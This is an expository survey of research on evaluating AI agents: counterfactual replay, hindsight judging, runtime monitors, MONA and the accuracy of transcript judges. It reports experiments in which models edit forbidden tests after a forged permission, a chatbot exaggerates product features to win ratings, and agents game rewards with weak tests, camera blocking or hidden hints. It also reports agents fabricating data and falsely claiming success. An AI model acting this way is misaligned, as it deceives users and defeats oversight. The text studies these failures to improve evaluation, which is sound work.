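In simple simulations, agents trained with relative reachability did take the sushi away under the starting-state baseline. When the penalty also covered reversible changes, agents under the baseline of doing nothing from the start collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline, in which the agent does nothing only at the latest step, avoided both problems.

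The stepwise baseline alone misses delayed damage. If the agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the baseline also contains a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline if the agent did nothing more, and compare the results. Their agents had a perfect model of a very small world, but an assistant in a busy office would not have a perfect model of its surroundings. On the winding road, the agent needs a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road, but they note that it is difficult to define such a default for every task.

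Compared with the starting-state baseline, nothing is wrong with the budget file at the end, because the file is back. The stepwise baseline can penalise the deletion when it happens, but it gives the assistant no reason to restore the file afterwards, because the comparison at that point is with doing nothing, which would leave the file missing.

### A run that happened to end safely

An agent may follow a rule throughout a run only because nothing tempted it to do otherwise. Reliable compliance is a stronger property, and one way to define it is to choose a set of conditions C and a small tolerance ε, and require that

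P(violation | c) ≤ ε for every condition c in C.

A single clean run shows only that a violation was not certain in one of those conditions. The definition also depends on which conditions the evaluator includes in C, since no agent will comply under every conceivable pressure.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, varied the conditions around one rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each had to repair seven pieces of software. Each contained a real bug and also a test that no correct repair could pass. The instructions forbade the agents to edit the tests. Every attempt at a task started from the same saved state, but the message describing the problem came in four versions:

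- it said only that the tests contained a contradiction;
- it added that another agent had edited the tests without being punished;
- it added that another agent had done so and had its change blocked and reversed;
- it added a forged permission to edit the tests.

None of the models edited a protected test in the first three versions. The table shows how many runs included such an edit when the message contained the forged permission. With "limited" tools, the agent had to write each change as a patch, while "open" tools let it run commands and edit files directly.

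| Model | Strict instructions, limited tools | Strict instructions, open tools | Standard instructions, limited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |

An evaluator who saw only the runs without the forged permission would have had no reason to suspect that the models differed. Gemini reversed its one edit on the next turn, so the final files were clean, as in the case of the restored budget.

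The samples are too small to show much about how often each model would break the rule. Zero edits in seven runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 41%. Sol's results also don't show that open tools made edits more likely, because two edits placed at random among the 14 runs with strict instructions would land in the same group 46% of the time. The experiment shows more convincingly that some models can treat an unverified permission as real.

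### Running the alternative

The most direct way to find out what an agent would have done is to run it again with one condition changed. The test for noninterference does this by changing only a secret. Researchers can sometimes simulate the alternative instead, as Luo and colleagues did when they re-rendered robot images with the other drawers closed.

Rerunning a long task from the beginning to test a change takes a lot of compute, and the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore keeps all the earlier steps fixed, edits what the model sees at one decision, and samples its next action many times with and without the edit. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, replays the run from there, and attributes any later difference to the missing document. That inference is safe only if the agent would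 have repeated its original behaviour with the document still there, and agents often vary between runs.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often an agent's luck changes by itself. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, all on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. Other models read each run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the state before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They also ran a placebo, in which the agent's own action was the "replacement", and scored each proposal as

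success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

Continuations that replayed the agent's own action at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Someone who changed one action, reran the task once and saw it succeed could therefore easily credit the change with a success that would have happened anyway. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed a different refund amount. None of the five continuations with that amount succeeded, compared with three of five with the original.

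A positive score means that the new action helps, but the original action may not have been the root cause of the failure. For example, an agent that misread a policy early on might still recover if somebody corrects the last refund.

Saved states can also omit details that affect what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and continued them with a fixed script. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, so tools failed at different moments in the copies than in the original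 run. Saving that position removed every difference.

Comparing copies with one another would not have revealed this error, nor would comparing final results, which were the same throughout. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend checking restored runs against the original before changing anything. When exact replay is impossible, as it may be with a model on a company's servers, they suggest running many unaltered continuations and comparing the distributions. Small differences can take thousands of runs to detect, as Xu calculated for leaks.

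### Creating the missing situation

Replaying a run helps if the run contains the decision the evaluator wants to test, but many runs don't. For example, an evaluator cannot learn how an agent handles insults from a transcript in which nobody insults it.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, let the judge create the situation it judges. Their agents play members of a five-person family in a life-simulation game. A designer has written 32 criteria for the agents' behaviour, such as whether a character who agrees to fetch a coffee does so. The online judge joins the game as a member of the family, asks for the coffee and watches what the character does. Two offline judges work from recordings of ordinary play. One reads the recording once, and the other can search it and reread parts. All three judges use GPT-5.4 mini and can answer "pass", "fail" or "insufficient evidence".

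| Measure | Offline, reads once | Offline, can search | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria with a pass or fail verdict | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| The same, for conflict and broken rules | 19% | 22% | 100% |
| Agreement with human labels | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Human-labelled failures found, of 144 | 12 | 46 | 87 |

Being able to search the recording did not lead judges to reach a verdict more often, which supports Ryu and colleagues' explanation that the relevant events were missing. However, the agreement figures exaggerate the offline judges' weakness, because "insufficient evidence" counts as a disagreement even though it may be the right answer for a recording in which nothing relevant happened. The online judge still missed 57 of the 144 failures, and it agreed with people on only 33% of the criteria about memory, where the evidence is spread over long histories.

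A judge that takes part can also spoil the test. If it asks, "You do remember that I was upset yesterday, don't you?", it supplies the memory it is meant to test. Ryu and colleagues filter out such questions. They also look at what the character does afterwards, which a leading question is less likely to determine.

### When the test itself changes behaviour

A small edit to a prompt can change several things at once, as the C-4 example showed. Zhang's standard instructions omitted some of the strict rules but also told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. When only the contradiction was described, Fable reported the problem to a human in all 13 runs under the strict instructions and in none of the seven runs under the standard ones. It edited no tests in either case, so an evaluator who treated reporting as the sign of good behaviour would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

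A model's response can also depend on where a message appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that moved false claims, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A tester who adds a message to a run therefore has to choose its apparent sender as carefully as its wording.

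Editing an agent's history can also put it in a situation that could never arise. Suppose a tester cuts the budget file's deletion from the transcript but doesn't restore the file. The assistant may then behave oddly because its history no longer matches the folder. To learn the full effect of deleting the file, the tester has to go back to a point before the deletion.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Gemini often treated the report of an unpunished agent as a trap or an attempt to manipulate it. That may be sensible caution, but it doesn't show what Gemini would do if it believed the message was genuine. Every version of Zhang's message also pointed out that editing the protected tests was an "out-of-scope option", which is unusual in a bug report. More repetitions would not help, because each would contain the same clue. If a model suspects a test and breaks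 a rule anyway, the violation is still informative, but good behaviour under the same suspicion is weaker evidence.

For the budget file, it would be better to remove any mention of the coming review from the original instructions, and leave everything else alone, than to add an announcement that nobody will check the folder. Users seldom say such things, so a prompt with that announcement would be a poor test.

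### Reasoning in place of a rerun

Reading an agent's stated reasoning takes much less effort than running the agent again, and it can reveal things that the agent's actions don't. With strict instructions, open tools and the forged permission, Sol seriously considered editing the protected test in five of seven runs but edited it in only two. In the other three, an evaluator who looked only at the files would not have known how close Sol came to breaking the rule.

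Stated reasoning and behaviour sometimes agree. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had. This change in behaviour supports its stated reasoning.

Without such a change, the reasoning is only the model's account. Zhang notes that it can show a model noticing a conflict or weighing an action, but cannot establish whether the model is sincere or has hidden goals. Companies also reveal different amounts of their models' reasoning, so Zhang does not compare how often different models' reasoning mentions particular things. A model that doesn't mention a coming check may still be responding to it.

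Labels that a judge assigns after reading a transcript have a similar weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such a label cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They cite a study of 150 runs in which one category of error, failure to verify work, was also frequent in runs that succeeded.

Stated reasoning is more useful for deciding which rerun to do. If the assistant wrote "I should restore this before the review", the reviewer has a specific condition to remove. Suppose the reviewer goes back to the moment after the deletion, removes every mention of the review, and runs the assistant 20 times. If it restores the file every time, the review probably made little difference, despite what the assistant wrote. If it usually leaves the file missing, but usually restores it when the review is mentioned, the reviewer has much better evidence that the review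 mattered than the assistant's sentence alone.

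## Judging during a process and judging after it

A reviewer who restores an assistant to an earlier moment and runs it again already knows how the original run ended, unlike someone watching the assistant live. A prefix judgment of an action uses only the part of the run up to that action, while a hindsight judgment also uses what came afterwards. A monitor that has to stop an agent in time can make only prefix judgments, but people who grade finished runs or use them for training can make either kind.

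### The cold mug

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher*, showed models different amounts of the same runs and asked whether each action had helped achieve the goal. Half of the models were decision models, which return a choice or a probability instead of text. The runs came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In one run, the agent has to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It puts the mug in the cabinet cold, takes it out, heats it in the microwave and puts it back. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 by a decision model called JEV.

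| Action | Run up to the action | With its immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Takes the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

With only the run so far, JEV scored the mistake highest and a step the agent needed lowest. Adding the immediate result made its judgments worse, because the mug was now in the cabinet, as the goal required. Opening the microwave scored well only once JEV's input included the agent heating the mug. The second look around scored low every time because the agent had just seen the same room.

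Across 167 runs, adding the immediate result moved actions by an average of 1.95 places in JEV's ranking, and adding the whole run moved them by 3.30. These figures measure how much the ranking changed, not whether it improved. Even with the whole run, JEV scored putting the cold mug away above going to the microwave.

The wording of the question also affected the scores. When Liu and colleagues asked whether each action had helped, JEV scored actions that completed part of the task 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was only 0.05 when they asked whether the task would succeed after the action, a question that has the same answer for every action in a finished run.

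In a more practical test, Liu and colleagues trained a small language model on the household tasks, adding JEV's scores to the usual reward.

| Scores added to the outcome reward | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|
| None | 72.8% |
| "Did it help?", run so far | 78.3% |
| "Did it help?", whole run | 82.9% |
| "Will the task succeed?", whole run | 69.3% |

JEV completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a model can be a useful judge of work it does badly. The differences between rows are less certain than they look. The first figure comes from another team's earlier paper, and the others average three evaluations of each trained model, which doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

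### Reckless choices that turn out well

Knowing the outcome helps a judge work out what an action contributed, but it can mislead the judge about whether the action was sensible at the time. Suppose an assistant deletes a budget file without checking for a backup, and a backup turns out to exist. A reviewer who knows the file was recovered may approve of the deletion, even though the same choice would lose the file permanently if there were no backup.

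Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. Forty people rated the thinking behind his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. The average was 7.5 when they read that he had won and −6.5 when they read that he had got nothing. The gamble was worth $240 on average in both cases, and the participants knew everything he had known, so the result gave them no information about the quality of his choice.

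Luck affected the participants' ratings even when the man made the cautious choice and took the $200. They rated him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

Outcomes can affect how people judge decisions even when those people think outcomes shouldn't count. In another of the experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions, and Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings had still depended on the outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

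For example, winning the lottery makes buying the ticket look wise, but the purchase still counts as a mistake under the regret measure.

Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence. A judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably suspect that a bad result came from a bad decision, and a series of results can show that the odds were worse than everyone thought. Reviewers of AI agents often don't know what the agent knew, because many transcripts leave out its reasoning. When the transcript does include this information, a reviewer could record a verdict on each risky action before reading what followed. Hiding the success and failure labels from judges, as Liu and colleagues did, is not enough, because the last few steps often reveal the result.

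### Rating advice before and after its consequences

A user who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is also judging too early to know the result, since the consequences of the advice are still to come. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by raising the user's hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed a remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main test was a shopping assistant:

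1. A user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of the features of three products, which the user cannot see.
2. The user questions the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. In ordinary RLHF, the user gives feedback at this point. In RLHS, a language model first simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to be 8K, and then the user gives feedback.
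4. Training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely.

A language model played the user during training, and the researchers measured the user's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while real benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained chatbot said two of the products had 8K resolution when none did. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

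Immediate feedback depends on what the user expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating, which is a form of deceptive inflation. The simulated outcome may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating doesn't make it more favourable.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios, with half using each chatbot. The participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and these returns gave the regret rate.

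| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study was an easy case for hindsight, though, because the participants chose from a few set questions and read prepared answers, and the consequence was a single fact that the researchers already knew. The consequences of medical or career advice can take years to appear and are much harder to simulate.

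### Catching a violation in time

Hindsight comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. A monitor can detect a breach of a safety property while the agent is still running, so it matters when the alarm goes off as well as whether it does. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measure this with an early intervention rate:

early intervention rate = rogue runs first flagged between steps r and r + 3 / all rogue runs flagged,

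where r is the step at which the agent first does something unauthorised. An alert before r earns no credit, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

Language models wrote the test runs, in which coding agents steal data, delete databases or leave themselves hidden access. The researchers based the runs on 127 incident patterns, and reviewers checked the position of r in each run. The final comparison used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones.

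| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| Language model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Rules first, model for unclear cases | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The rules flagged most of the rogue runs, but on average five steps before the violation, in response to harmless code. Their timing was no better than picking a step at random, which would score 0.24. Felicia and colleagues conclude that no monitor of this kind is suitable for live oversight. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion, since they tested one set of text-matching rules and one set of behavioural constraints. A narrow rule, such as one that blocks refunds without an eligibility check, might do much better.

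The early intervention rate ignores the runs that a monitor misses, so a monitor that caught one rogue run promptly and missed the other 107 would score 1. Multiplying the rate by the share of rogue runs flagged corrects this, and gives about 85% for the language model and 20% for the rules. The rate also gives full credit to an alert three steps late, which would not help if the agent deleted a database at step r. The language model did well on timing, because it checked each action before the agent carried it out and its median delay was zero.

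In the researchers' larger collection of runs, only 8.1% were rogue. At that rate, about 60% of the language model's alerts would be correct, compared with 9% of the rules' alerts. If one run in a thousand were rogue, fewer than 2% of the language model's alerts would be correct.

### Warning before anything has gone wrong

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, try to give warning even earlier by treating risk as something that builds up over a run. After each step t, their monitor estimates

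q(t) = P(the run ends up unsafe | the run up to step t).

A language model reads the run, and a smaller network tracks how that model's internal activity changes from step to step. Training requires only one label per run. It lowers the risk estimates throughout safe runs and raises them towards the end of unsafe ones.

In one ten-step run, an agent collects details about sales leads, stores personal information and uses access tokens for increasingly sensitive operations. It finally creates a checkout session without asking for confirmation. TRACES's estimate jumps at step 6, before the checkout. If the checkout is the first violation, *StepShield* would treat an alert at step 6 as premature. The alert could still be useful if it led someone to require confirmation before any payment.

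The training rewards estimates that rise during unsafe runs, so the rising estimate is not independent evidence that the risk was rising. The comparison with safe runs is more informative. On ATBench, a collection of agent runs, TRACES scored 82.2 for separating unfinished unsafe runs from safe ones. Chance is about 50, and the best earlier monitor scored 62.9.

Li and colleagues also tested variants of their monitor on ATBench, which show what earlier warnings cost.

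| Version of the monitor | Unsafe runs flagged before the end | Early alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores steps separately, then combines the scores | 23.2% | 95.8% |
| Full TRACES | 41.4% | 75.9% |
| Trained to treat every part of an unsafe run as unsafe | 86.9% | 56.6% |

About half the runs were unsafe, so the last version's alerts were only slightly more accurate than random ones. A better monitor could improve on these figures but not eliminate the trade-off, because some safe and unsafe runs begin the same way.

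How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Let C be the cost of pausing a safe run and H the harm that pausing an unsafe run prevents. Pausing is worthwhile on average if qH is greater than (1 − q)C, which means

q > C / (C + H).

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the monitor should pause the agent whenever the risk exceeds 1%, even though 99 of every 100 alarms at 1% risk would be false. That may be acceptable when a pause takes a minute and the agent could erase a database, but not if reviewers get so many alerts that they approve everything without looking.

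### Schemes that span several steps

Judging whole runs can also create a problem in training. If an agent's reward depends on how the run ends, training reinforces any early action that led to a high reward, including actions that made the evaluation easier to pass. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking.

They demonstrated it with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that had to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests for its program, and was rewarded if the tests were valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. It then wrote the program and was rewarded for passing those tests. If the problem is to recognise prime numbers, for example, tests that use only 4, 6 and 8 are correct, but a program that always answers "no" passes them all.

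Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests of this kind, because the test-writing step received credit for the program's later score. The reward was high, but the programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests.

The researchers' alternative is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action to maximise only

reward for this step + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

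The overseer makes the forecast without observing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee. In the programming task, the reward for good tests served as the forecast. MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training and changed only which steps received credit for them. Over ten training runs, it earned less of the measured reward than ordinary training but produced better programs, so choosing between the methods by training reward would have favored the one that produced worse programs.

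The task was artificial in one respect, because the researchers instructed Gemini to act as a bad programmer. It was already good at such problems, and the instruction left room for training to improve its performance.

An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would have discouraged it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests, so developers have to keep steps short enough to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

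*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a later test, shows how much depends on the overseer. It uses another of the original tasks, in which an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
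|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original work. In the last row, the overseer was a pair of classifiers trained on examples. The lack of cheating in that row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task may also be unable to cheat. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might increase honest success, cheating or both.

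### Forecasts and observed outcomes

RLHS and MONA seem to recommend opposite things. RLHS replaces the user's forecast with a simulated consequence, whereas MONA forbids the overseer to use consequences at all. Farquhar and colleagues address this conflict and argue that hindsight feedback invites multi-step schemes.

Their evidence comes from a task in which a model summarises a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. In one version, they judged each summary by passing it to a second, fixed model and scoring that model's decision. The summarising model learned to hint at nationality by describing the same finances more or less favourably. Training one step at a time did not prevent this, because each summary's score still depended on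 the decision that followed.

Feedback based on forecasts has the weakness that RLHS was designed to fix. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its overseer expect good results, much as the shopping assistant did with its customers.

Which method is safer depends on what the agent can influence and what the outcome measure leaves out. A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so its advice can be reliably checked in hindsight. The programming agent wrote the tests that determined its own score, and the score in the loan task rewarded the model for using information it was supposed to ignore. In the last two cases, a judge who trusted the measured outcome would have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

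The same distinction applies to Liu and colleagues' training method. Their most successful judge scored each action after seeing its consequences, which MONA rules out. This was probably harmless in the household tasks, where the simulator checks whether the mug is hot and in the cabinet. It would be riskier with an agent that keeps its own record of whether the mug is hot.

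## How well people and models read long records

When a judge gets a full transcript wrong, the transcript may lack the information needed, or the judge may have missed it. One way to tell is to compare two judges on the same transcript. If one is usually right, the transcript must contain the information, and the other judge's errors come from missing or misreading it.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model divided each of 305 tasks into subgoals. People corrected the subgoals where necessary, then labelled every step of an agent's attempt. The table shows how closely labels from a second person and from GPT-5.6 Sol matched those labels. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a reader misses real cases or reports false ones.

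| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal possible here? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

People and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same screenshots, so the low score for possibility is mostly due to the model misreading them. The model was too optimistic, judging the subgoal impossible at 5.1% of steps, compared with 15.3% for people.

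### Good work on the wrong task

Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, tested whether models notice when a competent piece of work isn't what the user asked for. They built the test as follows:

1. Annotators write two closely related instructions that differ in a requirement that matters.
2. They carry out both tasks on a computer and record each one.
3. Each recording, paired with its own instruction, is a candidate success. Paired with the other instruction, it is a candidate failure.
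4. Reviewers check the candidates and discard the doubtful ones.

This produced 1,373 items (523 successes and 850 failures) from 166 hours of recordings, with a median length of 121 steps. The failures look as finished as the successes. Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 98.9% of recordings when it judged them without seeing any instruction.

In one item, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent. Over 115 steps in two drawing programs, the person draws a pentagon instead, recolours it and exports the logo. Everything after the wrong shape goes as planned, so most of the recording looks successful. The pentagon remains in the finished logo, so a judge could catch the mistake by comparing the logo with the instruction.

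Lù and colleagues focused on 528 harder items that three other models had often misjudged. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, scored 80.9%. It rejected 90.0% of the failures but also 28.2% of the successes. Qwen 3.6 27B, which read the whole recording at once, tended to err the other way, accepting 93.8% of the successes but also 38.5% of the failures. Newer models may do better, and several of the models tested already scored above 90% on the easier items.

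An earlier test, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), used failures that agents produced themselves. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents, and the paper compared their verdicts with those of 12 language-model judges. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge called successful were not. This figure isn't directly comparable with balanced accuracy, because precision also depends on how often the agents succeed.

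The web agents' records included their written reasoning, which sometimes misled the judges. One agent had to filter a list by an ID, failed several times, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. AgentHorizon's recordings contain only screenshots and actions, so its judges never faced this problem. A judge that does well on those recordings could still trust an agent's description of its own work too much.

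### Actions that nobody asked for

AgentHorizon sorts failures into three types. A critical mistake means the main goal was not achieved. In a misunderstanding, the person gets a detail wrong without causing outside harm. In a bad side effect, the person achieves the goal but also does something unrequested that causes harm, creates a risk or leaves a mess to clean up. The table shows how often three judges with search tools rejected a failure and correctly named its type.

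| Type of failure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | 77.7% | 75.8% | 57.5% |
| Misunderstanding | 72.9% | 71.4% | 87.3% |
| Bad side effect | 24.1% | 12.1% | 7.3% |

Side effects are easy to overlook because an instruction lists only what should happen. A judge can look for each listed item in the recording, but to find an extra action, the judge has to go through the whole recording and decide whether anyone wanted each action. In one case, the person finished a project update and posted it to a channel for all staff, which was the wrong audience. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

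Side effects are also easy to misclassify. Posting to the wrong channel could count as misreading the instruction, and it becomes a side effect only because other people saw the message. For GPT-5.5, classification seems to have been a larger problem than detection. The harder items included 301 failures, of which 107 were side effects, and GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 30 of the 301. Even if all 30 had been side effects, it would still have rejected 72% of the side effects, but it often labeled them as another kind of failure.

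In AgentRewardBench, a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged side effects far too often. Experts found side effects in only 6.5% to 7.2% of the runs it flagged for them, depending on what the judge was shown of the final page.

### Sensing a risk and finding the step

A reviewer may sense that a run went wrong but be unable to say where. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) tested these two abilities separately on 596 agent runs averaging 24 steps. Nobody attacks or tricks the agents in these runs, and the researchers inserted most of the faults. In one run, a search for a hotel's address fails, but the agent reports that it has retrieved all the addresses and makes one up.

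| Task (F1 score out of 100) | Trained people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the run is unsafe | 91.0 | 80.3 | 76.1 |
| Find the faulty steps | 89.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Find them and name the fault, from 12 types | 73.2 | 36.1 | 36.7 |

The last row gives the Strict-F1 scores. No other model in the main comparison scored above 36.7. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason didn't raise its score, which was 37.9 with no extended reasoning and 37.3 with the most.

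High scores in the middle row are easier to get than they look, because an answer counts as correct if it is within three steps of the fault. In a 24-step run with one fault near the middle, a random guess would be right 29% of the time. The human scores may also be higher than an ordinary reviewer's, because the three people had trained on the fault types alongside the annotators.

High scores for finding faulty steps also need checking. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a set of runs with inserted errors in which the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Judges trained on the set's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but they had learned to find where the reasoning stopped. They lost up to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error.

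*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found a similar shortcut in a set of shop tasks where agents often left something undone. Always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, far more often than any real method. Part of the difficulty was deciding which step to blame for something that never happened, since two careful readers could understand a run equally well and still name different steps. A judge became more accurate when the researchers told it to choose the point where the agent gave up.

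### Whole records, separate spans and searches

A judge can read a record all at once, read it in pieces and combine the verdicts, or search it for what seems relevant. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compares reading all at once with a system built around spans, each covering one call to a model or a tool. Both methods used GPT-5.4 on records of 148 runs, in which annotators had marked 841 errors.

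| Measure | Whole record | Span-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged spans that contained a marked error, research tasks | 29% | 82% |
| Flagged spans that contained a marked error, software tasks | 7% | 86% |
| Naming the kinds of error, research tasks (F1) | 43 | 55 |
| Naming the kinds of error, software tasks (F1) | 50 | 70 |

When given the whole record, GPT-5.4 was fairly good at identifying what kinds of error occurred but rarely located them correctly. The software runs were longer, and 23% didn't fit in its input.

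Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, an evaluation company, and the comparison favours their system in one respect, because a judge reading all the spans has to report the identifier of the faulty one, while a judge reading a single span doesn't. The percentages also exclude errors that a judge failed to flag. The annotators sometimes blamed the model's span and sometimes the tool's span for the same malformed command.

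Someone who reads a record in pieces can miss problems with the run as a whole. In one run, an agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video and eventually invented them. Checks on individual spans caught a malformed command but missed that the agent had never found relevant evidence and kept repeating actions that failed. Checks on the whole run caught both of those problems but missed the malformed command, which is why Madvil and colleagues' system uses both kinds of check. The system normally fails a run if any span fails, so a harmless formatting error can fail an otherwise good run.

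Faults that depend on how separate moments relate are the hardest to catch when a record is read in pieces. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the judge that monitored their company's food-ordering agent. In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation looks fine unless the judge compares it with the allergy and the contents of the cart. They report that the judge was worse at catching faults that spanned more of the conversation.

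Missed faults were only part of the problem. The judge often understood the record, but its findings had no effect. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes describing faults in the cart or the confirmation of an order. It had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The system that decided whether a conversation passed never used the judge's scores, and all 220 passed. These figures come from one product, and a different marking form might have prevented most of these problems.

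OSWorld-Pro first asked a model about each step and subgoal separately, then gave it a memory of earlier answers, and finally put the entire run into one request. The questions overlapped heavily, so asking them together avoided a lot of repetition. But a run could include hundreds of screenshots, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large.

AgentHorizon's results for searching are mixed on the harder items, although searching might be expected to combine the advantages by letting a judge look closely at a few moments without reading the rest.

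| Model | Whole recording at once | Searching with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
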